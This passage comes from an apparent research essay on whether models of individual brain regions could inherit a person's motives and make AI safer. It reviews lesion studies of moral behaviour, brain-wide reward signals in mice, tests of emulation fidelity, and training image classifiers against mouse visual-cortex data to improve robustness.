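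If this picture is right, the valuation system weighs considerations when an adult makes a choice, and during childhood it helps the rest of the brain learn what is worth caring about. An adult who loses the vmPFC keeps some of that learning, such as the knowledge that stealing is wrong.

### Brain damage followed by crime

Phineas Gage became antisocial after an iron rod damaged his medial frontal lobes. But Charles Whitman, who murdered 16 people, had a tumour in his right temporal lobe. In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) tried to explain how damage in such different places could lead to similar behaviour.

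A search of the medical literature found 17 patients with a clear link in time between a brain lesion and crime. Fifteen had no record of criminal behaviour before the lesion, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the 17 had committed violent crimes. Nine lesions were in the medial frontal or orbitofrontal cortex, and six were in the temporal lobe, three of them in or near the amygdala. One was higher up in the medial frontal lobe, and one affected the ventral striatum and part of the orbitofrontal cortex. At least seven lesions did not reach the vmPFC or orbitofrontal cortex.

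Darby and colleagues then used a method called lesion network mapping. They traced each lesion onto a standard brain and used a database of fMRI scans from healthy people at rest to find regions whose activity rises and falls with activity at the lesion site. They overlaid the 17 resulting maps. All the lesion sites were connected in this sense to the lower orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes, and 16 were connected to the vmPFC and the nucleus accumbens, which is part of the striatum. The pattern differed from that of 63 lesions that had caused other neurological syndromes.

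The shared network overlapped with regions active in studies of value-based decisions and of thinking about other people's minds. It did not overlap significantly with regions linked to self-control or, more surprisingly, to empathy. The researchers found nearly the same network in another 23 offenders with brain lesions, although it was uncertain whether their lesions came before their crimes.

This evidence has several limits. The connection data come from healthy brains, not the patients' own. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre pointed out that journals are more likely to publish the case of a patient who turns to crime than the case of one with the same lesion who doesn't. Only a small fraction of people with damage in any of these places become criminals, so a lesion is at most one cause among several. *The origins of evil* (2022) reanalysed the same 17 lesions using brain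 activity during tasks. The maps for individual lesions overlapped by less than 30%, which suggests that the patients have less in common than the original analysis implied.

Later work points to roughly the same regions. *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression* (2026) grouped patients who had become aggressive after brain injuries by the networks their lesions affected. One group, 47 patients with lesions connected to the vmPFC, included 25 of the 30 patients with reported criminal behaviour. Dolan (2025) reports a study that linked criminal behaviour, particularly violence, to damage in the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the front of the temporal lobe with the orbitofrontal cortex. If damaging the connection between two regions can have effects like those of damaging the regions themselves, then motives depend on signals between the regions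 as well as on activity within them.

### People who lose their visual cortex

A stroke that destroys the primary visual cortex on both sides leaves a person blind or nearly blind. Some patients can still point to objects they say they can't see, because other pathways carry some visual information. Patients' lives change enormously and many become depressed, but loss of guilt and a new willingness to harm people are not recognised effects. We have no reason to expect that a patient who found the wallet by touch would treat it differently than before the stroke.

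This is ordinary clinical knowledge, not the result of a controlled comparison. The closest we have is the group of 12 patients in the study by Koenigs and colleagues whose damage was outside the emotion-related areas. They judged the dilemmas much as healthy people did, so brain damage in general doesn't seem to produce the vmPFC patients' answers. However, that group wasn't selected for visual damage. A stroke that destroys visual cortex can also reach the hippocampus and affect memory.

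People who lose their visual cortex go blind but keep largely the same motives, while losing the vmPFC changes what people care about and leaves their sight and intelligence largely intact. Neurologists call this pattern a double dissociation, and it is better evidence than either finding alone. The vmPFC patients alone could not rule out that moral judgment is delicate and that any serious brain damage would disturb it.

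### Reward and choice signals across the brain

Recordings from animals seem to show something different. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between neuroscience groups, trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories to do the same task. A mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a small wheel with its front paws to bring the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. While the mice did this, the researchers recorded the electrical activity of neurons with thin probes inserted across the brain. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

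The probes reached 279 brain areas and recorded 75,708 cleanly separated neurons. The researchers tested whether they could use a simple statistical model to infer facts about a trial from the activity in one area. They could infer whether the mouse had been right, and so had received water, from the first fifth of a second of activity after the outcome in nearly every area they examined. They could also predict which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel from activity in many areas, including the primary visual cortex. This analysis didn't separate the choice from what the mouse had just seen, so the team also looked at single neurons while holding the stimulus constant. About 4% of neurons still tracked the coming choice, compared with 0.5% that tracked the side of the stimulus.

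The strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and many cortical areas had relatively weak ones. Meshulam and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a model in which only a limited set of systems serves a given behaviour.

The reward signals are harder to interpret because a mouse that gets water also licks. Activity across much of the brain oscillated about ten times a second during reward delivery, in time with the licking. Meshulam and colleagues accept that the widespread reward signals may partly or mainly reflect these movements.

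In *Reward coding across mouse visual cortical areas*, Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 54 mice that earned water by licking when a picture changed. They picked out neurons whose activity around the time of the reward differed both from their activity when the same pictures played without any task or water and from their activity when the mouse missed a change. Of 54,039 recorded units (single neurons or small clusters), 11,032, or about one in five, met both criteria. Most of these fired less around the reward, especially in the primary visual cortex.

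Licking could also explain these responses, since the water typically arrived within 10 milliseconds of a lick. The researchers therefore compared rewarded licks with the many unrewarded ones. Depending on the visual area, between 75% and 89% of the selected units responded differently to the two. Licking alone is thus an unlikely explanation, although the mice also saw somewhat different things after the two kinds of lick.

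Similar evidence comes from people. In *Neural dynamics of reward probability coding*, volunteers watched a simulated slot machine while a scanner measured their brains' magnetic fields. About 155 milliseconds after a cue appeared, their visual cortex responded more strongly when the cue made a win more likely.

### Decoding and dependence

All of these recordings show that researchers can *decode* something from an area, meaning that the area's activity carries information about it. Let $A_R$ be the activity in region $R$ and $V$ some fact about the trial, such as whether the mouse got water. Then $V$ is decodable from $R$ if

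$$P(V \mid A_R) \neq P(V)$$

for at least some patterns of activity. In other words, seeing the activity changes the odds that an observer should give to $V$.

Lesion studies test whether behaviour *depends* on an area. Let $B$ be the choice that the animal or person makes. Then $B$ depends on $R$ if

$$P(B \mid \mathrm{do}(R\ \text{off})) \neq P(B)$$

where "do" means that somebody, or some injury, actually switches the region off. This second condition is a bit too easy to meet. Returning a wallet depends on the parts of the brainstem that control breathing, but nobody would say that honesty sits there. For a motive to depend on a region in an interesting sense, losing the region has to change what someone pursues while leaving them able to perceive, think and act.

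Decoding a signal from a brain region doesn't show that motives or judgment depend on that region. One could decode reward from the mouse's tongue, since the tongue moves when water arrives, but the tongue doesn't make the mouse value water. Similarly, a reward signal in visual cortex might be a copy of one that originates elsewhere. Meshulam and colleagues themselves note that experimenters can sometimes silence areas thought to be central to a decision without much effect on behaviour.

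The signals in visual cortex seem to come at least partly from elsewhere in the brain. *Contributions of cortical feedback to sensory processing in primary visual cortex* lists possible sources, including dopamine neurons in the midbrain, the prefrontal cortex and the basal forebrain. In one set of experiments, rats learned that a visual cue meant water after a certain delay, and neurons in their primary visual cortex came to signal that delay. Input from the basal forebrain was needed to learn a new delay but not to signal one the rat already knew. A region outside the visual cortex therefore helps train it, and the visual cortex then keeps a trace of what it has learned.

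Monk, Allard and Hussain Shuler (2021), in *Visual Cues Predictive of Behaviorally Neutral Outcomes*, note other work suggesting that this timing activity in the visual cortex helps determine when animals act to get a reward after a visual cue. The visual cortex therefore does more than passively record images. However, an animal that lost this activity would presumably still want the water but would reach for it at the wrong moment.

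Inference from lesions also has gaps. If two regions can do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, even though the job depends on the pair. A brain can also reorganise after an injury, which can hide what the lost region used to do. And a lesion can disturb distant regions that relied on the damaged one, which is why Darby and colleagues mapped networks. The lack of moral change after damage to visual cortex is therefore good evidence that motives don't need visual cortex, but weaker evidence that it never contributes to them.

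### How far motives are distributed

Information about rewards and choices is distributed across most of the mouse brain, and at least some of it reaches human visual cortex. The abilities needed to make a judgment are also distributed. To decide what to do about the wallet, the woman has to recognise it, remember what the law says and imagine how the owner feels, and these abilities draw on much of the cortex.

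In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) gave moral dilemmas to patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need for forming memories and imagining scenes. These patients were less willing than healthy people to harm one person to save several, whereas patients with vmPFC damage are more willing. They also showed more emotional arousal. So damage to different structures can shift moral judgment in opposite directions, and one of those structures, the hippocampus, is better known for memory than for motivation.

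Motives depend on much more localized tissue. Injuries that change what people care about but spare their intelligence and senses fall disproportionately in the frontal, temporal and striatal parts of the valuation system or in the fibres between them. The system's deeper parts matter too. People with Parkinson's disease lose many of their dopamine neurons and often become apathetic, and some who take drugs that imitate dopamine begin to gamble compulsively.

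"Concentrated" here means in a network, not in a single spot. The 17 patients in the crime study had no damaged region in common. The human evidence comes from small groups, often selected because something had gone wrong, and the brain-wide map covers mice making a very simple choice for water. A mouse deciding whether to turn a wheel may use its brain differently from a person making a decision about a stranger's property.

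Lesion studies identify structures that people need in order to have normal motives, but two people with healthy valuation systems may still disagree about keeping the £200. The difference presumably lies in their synaptic strengths, both inside the valuation system and in the memories and habits that feed into it. Lesion studies can't locate such a difference, because an injury removes the general capacity and the individual's version of it together.

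## Whether part of a brain can inherit a person's motives

The inheritance argument is about whole brains. With "region" in place of "brain", it runs:

1. The causal organisation of a brain region produces the person's motives and judgment.
2. A faithful model of the region copies that organisation.
3. So the model has the person's motives and judgment.
4. Human motives and judgment are safe enough.
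5. So the model is safe enough.

Current models of visual cortex don't satisfy step 2, because they predict responses without copying the wiring, but better models might. The bigger problem is step 1, which seems to be false of every region. Even the vmPFC, whose loss noticeably changes moral choices, has nothing to evaluate without signals from the amygdala, the midbrain and the senses.

Someone could rescue step 1 by weakening "produces" to "contributes to", since most regions probably contribute something to a person's motives. But then step 3 doesn't follow. All that follows is that the model has whatever the region contributed. To see what that is, let $x_t$ be the state of the region at time $t$, $u_t$ the signals it receives from the rest of the brain and body, and $y_t$ the signals it sends out:

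$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), \qquad y_t = g(x_t)$$

A perfect model of the region consists of $f$ and $g$. It doesn't specify where the input $u$ comes from or what the output $y$ does. But a motive is a tendency of the whole loop. Wanting to return the wallet partly means that the woman keeps trying when the first phone number is wrong and stops once the owner has the wallet. The same $f$ and $g$ could be part of a loop that returns wallets or one that steals them.

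Gradual replacement is a reasonable argument for whole brain emulation, but it doesn't show that a model of one region would inherit a person's motives. Suppose surgeons replaced one region of the woman's brain with a perfect model that received and sent the same signals. She would presumably still want the same things, and if the surgeons did this to every region in turn, the resulting emulation would have her motives. But her motives survive the first operation because the rest of her brain still supplies $u$ and acts on $y$. When an engineer connects the same model to a drone, the rest of her brain is no longer there to do either.

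Step 4 also becomes harder to defend. Our evidence about how safe people are comes from whole people, whose motives restrain one another. Ambition, for example, is much less worrying in someone who can feel guilty. A system that inherited ambition without guilt could well be more dangerous than one that inherited none of a person's motives.

### Half the neurons and half the motives

The cerebellum is a good reason to doubt that a model inherits a person's motives in proportion to how much of the brain it covers, with a model of half the brain having half of the motives, or all of them at half strength. The cerebellum contains roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons but mainly helps to coordinate movement, although it also plays some part in thought and emotion. Even a perfect model of it would therefore include very little of what the person cared about.

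A person can also keep most of their motives after losing one cerebral hemisphere. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. The patient loses half of the visual field and much of the use of one hand, but usually still has recognisable likes, attachments and plans. The remaining hemisphere has its own frontal cortex, striatum and amygdala, and remains connected to the hypothalamus and brainstem. This suggests that how much of the brain is left matters less than whether the remaining parts still form a working loop.

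A toy calculation shows why losses inside the valuation system aren't proportional either. Suppose the woman's prefrontal cortex compares the appeal of the money, $m$, with the owner's distress, $d$, and that over her life she has learned to give distress twice the weight:

$$V(\text{keep}) = m - 2d$$

If $m = 3$ and $d = 2$, keeping the wallet has a value of −1, and she returns it. If half of the distress signal is missing, so that $d = 1$, the value is +1 and she keeps it. The loss reverses her choice in this case but doesn't change what she does in cases where the two considerations were never close, so it doesn't make her half as honest. If both signals are missing, the value is zero and she has no preference.

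Her weights stayed the same throughout, but her behavior depended on signals from outside the region that holds them. Anyone who models that region in isolation needs another source for those signals.

### Visual cortex alone

A model of visual cortex needs images and a substitute for the signals that, in a real brain, convey how alert the animal is and what it is attending to. It also needs a system that uses its output. The developer chooses all of these, and could attach the same model to a machine that sorts recycling or to one that aims a weapon.

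Visual cortex carries information about reward, so a very good model of it might contain some evidence of what the animal had learned to expect, and a researcher could perhaps read that evidence. But nothing in the model would make it pursue the reward, and there is no reason to think that a developer who attached an agent to the model would give the agent the animal's goals.

The tests suited to such a model are just as narrow. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, mention researchers who used visual acuity tests to compare a fully detailed model of primary visual cortex with a simplified one. This is a sensible way to find out how much detail seeing requires, but a model could get a perfect score with any motives or none.

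### Hippocampus alone

The hippocampus is a harder case because it holds personal memories. A sufficiently faithful copy of one woman's hippocampus might contain traces of the day she found a wallet and what she did with it. Linssen and Koene warn that missing synapses in a scan of a person could erase or distort memories. They point to the reconstruction of a fruit fly larva's brain, where manual checks suggested that the map had missed some synapses.

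The hippocampus receives patterns that the cortex has already processed, and it sends patterns back. Neuroscientists commonly think a hippocampal trace links activity in many parts of the cortex, so that a fragment of an experience can bring back the rest. Without the person's cortex, the traces would have no such activity to restore. The developer would have to supply a substitute, probably a network trained to turn hippocampal output into words or images, and that training would determine much of what the "memory" contained.

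Even if this worked, remembering that she once returned a wallet is different from being inclined to return the next one. McCormick and colleagues found that damage to the hippocampus can shift moral judgment, so the hippocampus has some bearing on motives. But it contributes a remembered or imagined scene to a decision, and other structures have to produce the sympathy or greed in response. The developer of an AI with access to her memories would choose whether it used them to give advice in her style or to answer her bank's security questions.

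### Prefrontal cortex alone

The prefrontal cortex is the best single candidate for inheriting a person's values. If the weights in the toy calculation exist anywhere in the brain, some of them are probably there, and a faithful copy would include them. The copy would still lack the signals that the weights apply to. The developer could supply these signals in several ways, but none of those ways is neutral.

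The simplest option is to hold the missing signals at typical levels, but this causes problems for dopamine. An enzyme called COMT breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and Linssen and Koene report that a common variant of its gene is associated with better working memory. If this variant affects how the region performs, a typical dopamine level will be wrong for many people. A constant level also removes the rises and falls that signal reward prediction errors.

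A developer could instead record the real signals from the person and play them back. But recordings cover only situations the person was in, and they can't respond to anything the model does. If the model decides to keep the wallet, the playback doesn't produce the guilt that would have followed.

The remaining option is to generate the signals with another network. That network could respond to new situations, but someone has to decide what counts as distress and how strongly to signal it. In the toy calculation, if the developer sets the distress signal to half strength, the model steals even though its weights are a perfect copy of an honest woman's. The developer could do this unintentionally and might not notice.

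The signals also have to arrive in the right code. The woman's prefrontal cortex learned over decades what particular patterns of activity from *her* amygdala mean. A generic amygdala, or a good copy of someone else's, would send different patterns, so she might give a loud noise the weight she learned to give another person's distress.

So a model of the woman's prefrontal cortex could inherit her way of weighing signals, provided it received the signals she would have received, in the same form. That is more useful than what a model of visual cortex offers. But to use the model safely, the developer would already need a good account of most of the rest of her valuation system.

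### Prefrontal cortex with striatum and amygdala

Adding the striatum and amygdala supplies much of what was missing, including the woman's own learned associations and habits. Copying the regions together from one person, with their connections, would also mostly solve the problem of the code. If such a system had eyes and a body and came across a wallet, it might well do what she would do.

The partial copy would still have gaps. The striatum's output reaches the cortex through the pallidum and thalamus, so the developer has to supply those. The senses and memory are outside the model too. The most important gap is probably the midbrain and hypothalamus, which help determine what counts as a reward. A person doesn't choose to find water rewarding when thirsty or company rewarding when lonely. Somebody has to specify what the partial copy finds rewarding, which gives them a great deal of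 control over what it comes to want.

How much control depends on how quickly the copy learns. In the simplest model of learning from reward prediction errors, the value of an action moves a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the reward $r$ each time the action is taken. After $n$ repetitions, an action that began with value $V_0$ has the value

$$V_n = (1-\alpha)^n\, V_0 + \left[1 - (1-\alpha)^n\right] r$$

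The first term is what remains of the person's learning, and the second is what the developer's reward has put in its place. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the inherited value has a weight of 35% after ten repetitions and less than 1% after 44. A person's values surely change more slowly than this, because they don't all depend on one learning rule and people can act on principle when it isn't rewarded. But the direction of change is right. If the copy learns, its motives gradually become those that the developer rewards. If the developer switches learning off, the copy keeps the person's motives but can't adjust to no longer being a woman with a job and a family.

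Real people also change when their surroundings reward different things, but a person's body keeps producing needs and aversions that no employer or government can alter. The partial copy has no such fixed source of motives unless somebody builds one.

This fourth model is the only one of the group that clearly could act on inherited motives, at least for a while. Because it can pursue goals, it is also the only one for which inheriting those motives incompletely looks dangerous in itself. It is a long way from existing. Nobody has copied these structures from a single person, and two of them lie deep in the brain, where recording from large numbers of single cells is especially hard.

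### Nobody in particular

The four cases assumed that the region came from one person, but most real models of brain regions don't represent a single person's brain. Researchers can rarely put electrodes into human brains unless a patient already needs surgery, so the detailed models are based largely on mice and macaques, and many pool data from several animals.

Pooling data from many people removes the individual differences that the inheritance argument depends on. Suppose that half of a group always return wallets and the other half always keep them. A model fitted to the whole group will predict a 50% chance of return, which is accurate for the group but wrong about every member. Averaging does less harm in visual cortex, where different animals' neurons do similar jobs. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, most individual differences lie in the brain's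 wiring, not in the rules by which synapses change. A shared model is likely to lose those differences in wiring.

The problem extends beyond models of brain regions. According to the memo, the leading simulation of the roundworm *C. elegans* doesn't reproduce any individual worm, and the human emulations forecast for the 2040s would likely be "an aggregate generic brain" without anyone's personality. Bradley and Saad's Emma had the same defect because her parameters were averaged.

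Developers can partly undo pooling by adapting a shared model to one individual, as Wang and colleagues did with new mice. The same method might one day work for a particular person's choices. Adapting a model from one species to another is harder. A perfect copy of a mouse's valuation system would inherit the motives of a mouse, and male mice often kill pups that aren't theirs. Step 4 of the argument is about human motives.

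### Filling the gaps by training

Developers of brain models never have measurements of everything, so they often set the unknown quantities by training, adjusting them until the whole model performs well at something. Linssen and Koene expect that emulation builders may have to do some training before a network reconstructed from scans can carry out any computational task.

Some opponents of emulation research argue that this kind of gap-filling weakens the safety case, apart from any effect on AI capabilities. Many mechanisms can make a model perform well, and the human brain uses only a few of them. Success at a task is also much easier to measure than humanness or decency. So training tends to find a part that works, with little pressure to match the human one. The resulting model combines human and nonhuman mechanisms, and both shape its behavior.

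The opponents' example is a near-copy of a person that behaves like the original for about thirty seconds. Its builders copied the brain's fast electrical activity but couldn't measure how neurons change over hours and days, so they trained artificial learning rules to learn as well as the brain does. These rules make almost no difference over half a minute, so a test of that length would find nothing wrong. Over weeks, however, they determine what the copy remembers, what it comes to enjoy and whom it trusts, and it gradually becomes less like the person and more alien.

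The memo gives other reasons for scepticism about emulation, but it provides some support here. It says that many different synaptic rules could produce the same coarse measurements of brain activity, so the builders can't use such data to identify the correct rule. It adds that wrong rules might push an emulation into states that no biological brain could reach. Nobody knows how the copy would behave in such a state.

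Still, some gaps matter more than others. If builders estimate one electrical property of a neuron and know from biology that it must fall within a narrow range, training has little room to introduce anything strange. Training an artificial amygdala from scratch leaves much more room. What the training rewards also matters. A network fitted to one woman's own choices may pick up something of her character, but then the reason to trust it is that it imitates her well, which has little to do with copying her brain tissue.

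Someone who builds an agent around a model of a single brain region, such as visual cortex, has to train almost everything that determines what the agent does. The agent's behavior would therefore come almost entirely from that training, even if the model of the region were flawless.

### Whether brain data narrows the possibilities

The best reply is that brain data can help without supplying a person's motives directly. It might be enough for the data to rule out many of the systems training could otherwise produce, so that the rest are more humanlike on average. Mineault and colleagues take roughly this view of neuroscience in general. They doubt that data about any single level of description, from the brain's goals to its physical machinery, would be enough, but they expect each level to "add constraints" that together lead towards a safer system.

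One of their proposals, the embodied digital twin, fits this reply better than an isolated region does. Developers would train a model to predict an animal's brain activity and behaviour from what came before, then give it a simulated body in a virtual environment. Such a twin has a closed loop, so if the developers get an internal signal wrong, the error may show up as odd behaviour, whereas in a model of a region the developers' own inputs may hide it.

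Whether the narrowing works depends on which data the developers use. Let $T$ mean that a system performs well on its training tasks, $D$ that it also matches the brain data, and $H$ that it has humanlike motives. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(H \mid T, D)}{P(\lnot H \mid T, D)} = \frac{P(D \mid T, H)}{P(D \mid T, \lnot H)} \times \frac{P(H \mid T)}{P(\lnot H \mid T)}$$

The first fraction on the right is how many times as likely a system with humanlike motives is to match the data as a system without them. Suppose 10% of the systems that training might produce have humanlike motives. Systems with and without such motives would probably be about equally likely to match recordings from visual cortex, so the fraction is close to 1 and about 10% of the matching systems have humanlike motives. If systems with humanlike motives were five times as likely to match recordings from the valuation system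 during difficult choices, that share would rise to 36%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a better model of visual cortex doesn't make up for having no data on valuation.

The narrowing reply seems right in principle, but it gives very little support to existing region-level models. It would also establish less than the inheritance argument, because a system can be humanlike without being like anyone trustworthy. Mineault and colleagues themselves warn that replication can go wrong if physical details are inaccurate or the copy receives different inputs. They prefer to copy selected properties, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate.

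### Tests of fidelity

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely a model's behaviour matches that of either the original individual or stereotyped brains. The narrowing reply requires only the second kind of match, with people in general, but a model must match the individual to inherit that person's motives.

Two groups of tests have been proposed for comparing an emulation with the original brain. The first measures activity in the network: how often neurons fire, how regular the gaps between spikes are, how activity in different cells is correlated, and how the network responds to stimuli. The second uses standard tests of the emulated person's planning, attention, language, memory, social cognition, prosocial behaviour and personal memories. The aim in both is to match the original rather than to score well, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should also be dyslexic.

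Researchers can run only the network tests, and perhaps a few of the perception tests, on a region-level model. They can't test it for prosocial behaviour until they attach the rest of an agent, and then the score reflects the whole combination. To find out what the brain data contributed, they would have to compare agents that were otherwise the same. They could give several copies of one network identical task training, then add recordings from a volunteer's valuation system to one, recordings from her visual cortex to another, and scrambled recordings to a third. If the narrowing reply is right, the first should make more humanlike choices than the others in situations absent from their training.

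To test for inheritance, researchers would also need to compare her with other people. Let $A(M, P)$ be the share of new dilemmas on which model $M$ agrees with person $P$. For a model $M_P$ built from $P$'s brain, a useful measure is

$$F = A(M_P, P) - \text{average of } A(M_P, Q) \text{ over other people } Q$$

If the model agrees with the volunteer 80% of the time and with everyone else 80% of the time, $F$ is zero, and the model has learned how people typically answer rather than how she does. Her own consistency limits how high the agreement can go. If she repeats the test a month later and gives the same answer only 85% of the time, nobody should expect a copy to match her much more often than that.

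It is unclear what score would be high enough. Brown, a researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute, sees no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means for an emulation. Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient. They also expect an uploaded person's desires and goals to shift simply because life without a biological body is so different, and suggest this may be a reason to run the first tests immediately after uploading. Early tests would help separate copying errors from the effects of living without a body. But the near-copy with artificial learning rules would also score highest then, so researchers would have to repeat the tests over months.

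Mice would be a sensible place to start. A thirsty mouse will turn a wheel for water and usually stops once it has drunk enough. Researchers could build an embodied twin from recordings of one thirsty mouse, change only the twin's internal signal for thirst, and see whether it stops when the real animal does. If it keeps turning the wheel, it has copied the mouse's behaviour without the thirst that drives it. They could also keep recording from the living mouse for weeks while running the twin, and measure directly how far the twin drifts from the mouse. They couldn't do this with a person whose brain had been destroyed by scanning.

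## Robust perception from models of sensory cortex

A model of visual cortex might make AI safer by helping AI systems see more reliably, even if it doesn't reproduce anyone's motives. Mineault and colleagues propose this use for sensory digital twins.

A classifier is robust to adversarial examples if small deliberate changes to an image never alter its answer. For a classifier $f$, an image $x$ with the correct label $y$, and a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change $\delta$, this means

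$$f(x+\delta) = y \quad \text{for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

Researchers measure the size of a change in several ways. The $L_\infty$ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the $L_2$ measure is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and an ordinary image file divides that range into 255 steps, so an $L_\infty$ limit of 1/255 lets an attacker move each value by at most one step.

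Robustness to unfamiliar inputs is a looser idea, since even a system that fails gracefully can count as robust. A network that has learned shape and colour separately can recognise a pink elephant after seeing only grey ones. Researchers often test this kind of robustness with corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise, blur or fog.

Misperception is a safety problem because a system acts on what it perceives. A self-driving car with excellent rules about pedestrians will still hit one that it classifies as a shadow. Nobody can train it on every combination of events. Mineault and colleagues give the example of a child who runs into the street in a snowstorm while the traffic light is broken. Attackers can also cause mistakes deliberately with adversarial examples, and they don't need to see inside the network to do it. They can submit an image, note the answer, change the image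 a little and repeat until they have traced the boundary where the answer changes.

Making networks larger improves their robustness less than one might hope. Mineault and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the most robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny images, had taken about as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.5 and were still less robust than people. They cited a prediction that human-level robustness on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, would take orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-4. Animals seem to achieve robust perception with far less computation, which is a reason to study how they do it.

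### How much recording a twin needs

Mineault and colleagues collected results from ten studies that had built twins of visual areas and looked at how accuracy grew with recording time. They scored each twin by the fraction of *explainable* variance explained (FEVE), which, like Wang and colleagues' score, allows for noise in the neurons. The scores fit an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{FEVE}(t) = \sigma(a \log t + c), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

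Here $t$ is the recording time, and $a$ and $c$ are constants for each brain area. With a natural logarithm, the same law says that the ratio of explained to unexplained variance grows as a power of recording time:

$$\frac{\text{FEVE}}{1-\text{FEVE}} = e^{c}\, t^{a}$$

They projected from these curves that explaining 80% of the explainable variance would take about 3 hours of recording for the primary visual cortex (V1) of a macaque, 8 hours for mouse V1 and 26 hours for macaque V4, an area further along the visual pathway. That 80% would be a score of about 0.89 on the correlation scale that Wang and colleagues used for their mouse twin.

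Three hours is feasible, since a single session with modern probes lasts three or four. For V4, researchers would have to leave electrodes in place for days or use a method that lets them find the same cells again. But these are projections from studies that used different images and processed their data differently. All but one used still photographs, and the test images generally resembled the training images, which is the easiest case for a model.

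The 3, 8 and 26 hours mostly measure how long it takes to fit one neuron's readout. The shared core, which turns images into features, limits how well any readout can do, and it improves much more slowly as data is added. Mineault and colleagues fitted both parts to published recordings from mouse V1. They measured the amount of data as recording time multiplied by the number of neurons, and found an exponent of 1.13 for the readout but only 0.15 for the core. If their logarithms are natural, going from 50% to 80% takes about 3.4 times as much data for the readout and about 10,000 times as much for the core. An extrapolation that long from one dataset deserves little trust, but the difference between the exponents is large.

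Researchers can at least pool data for the core across animals. Mineault and colleagues also estimate that the number of neurons imaging can record at once has been doubling about every 1.6 years. A 10,000-fold increase requires thirteen doublings, which would take about twenty years at that pace without pooling.

A twin that explains 80% of the variance might still be easy to fool. The score is an average over ordinary images, but an attacker looks for the rare small changes to an image that make the twin's responses differ most from the animal's. The twin is also an artificial network and has whatever weaknesses such networks have. Mineault and colleagues knew of nobody who had simply trained a network to imitate neurons at scale and then attacked it.

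### Training a classifier to match a mouse

Researchers have instead used brain recordings to influence the training of ordinary image classifiers. In *neural-data regularisation*, they train an AI network on its task while also pushing its internal activity to resemble recorded brain activity. Li, Brendel and colleagues did this with recordings from mouse V1 in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019).

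The researchers showed mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time. Because a neuron's response to the same photograph varies a lot between showings, they trained a predictive model, in effect an early sensory twin, on the recordings and used its predictions as a less noisy substitute for the raw responses.

For each pair of photographs, Li and colleagues then calculated how similar the mouse's responses were. The predicted responses of all the neurons to photograph $i$ form a list of numbers. After subtracting the average response, they took the cosine of the angle between the lists for photographs $i$ and $j$. This cosine, $S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}$, is 1 if the two photographs produce the same pattern of activity and about 0 if the patterns are unrelated. They calculated $S_{ij}^{\text{net}}$ in the same way from the features inside the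 classifier.

The classifier's training minimised the sum of two losses:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha \left[\operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{net}} - \operatorname{arctanh} S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}\right]^2$$

The task loss penalises wrong labels on CIFAR-10, and the second loss penalises differences between the network and the mouse's V1 in how similar their responses to two photographs are. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the match matters. Suppose a pair has a similarity of 0.6 in the mouse and 0.2 in the network. The bracket is 0.20 − 0.69 = −0.49, so the squared penalty is 0.24, and training adjusts the network's features to make its responses to the two photographs more similar. The mouse never saw the CIFAR pictures, so training alternates between labelled CIFAR pictures and pairs of photographs the mouse saw, and both change the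 same weights.

Matching similarities removes the need to decide which artificial unit corresponds to which neuron. Li and colleagues also think it constrains the network more tightly than training it to predict each neuron's response through a layer of adjustable weights, because those weights could compensate for many differences in the underlying features.

The mice saw only clean images, so it is a little surprising that this helps with corrupted or adversarial ones. The usual explanation is that a photograph contains many patterns that predict its label, including large shapes that survive a bit of noise and faint textures that a tiny change can erase or reverse. Both work equally well on clean images, so ordinary training doesn't favour the more robust patterns. If two photographs share a faint texture that the mouse's neurons ignore, a network that relies on it will represent them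 as too similar, and the second loss will penalise it. The network therefore shifts towards features that the mouse also responds to, which evolution presumably selected partly for reliability.

At the highest level of random noise, the mouse-matched network classified about 50% of pictures correctly, compared with about 20% for the same network without matching. Matching the raw recordings instead of the predictive model's cleaned-up version didn't give the same improvement, so the predictive model was essential to the method.

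The adversarial results were much more modest. Li and colleagues measured the smallest change to each picture that would fool each network, and the table gives the median across pictures in the $L_\infty$ norm.

| Network | Median change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.0025 |
| Matched to features of another image network | 0.0028 |
| Matched to shuffled brain similarities | 0.0030 |
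| Matched to mouse V1 | 0.0034 |
| Adversarial training | 0.029 |

*Adversarial training* means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network to label them correctly. The network trained this way tolerated changes more than eight times as large as the mouse-matched network did. A network trained on shuffled brain similarities still got more than half of the gain, even though shuffling destroys the information about which photographs the mouse found alike. So only the remaining 0.0004 of the gain seems to come from what mouse V1 does. In the method's defence, Li and colleagues point out that adversarial training tends to protect against the type of attack used in training, whereas their network improved against several types.

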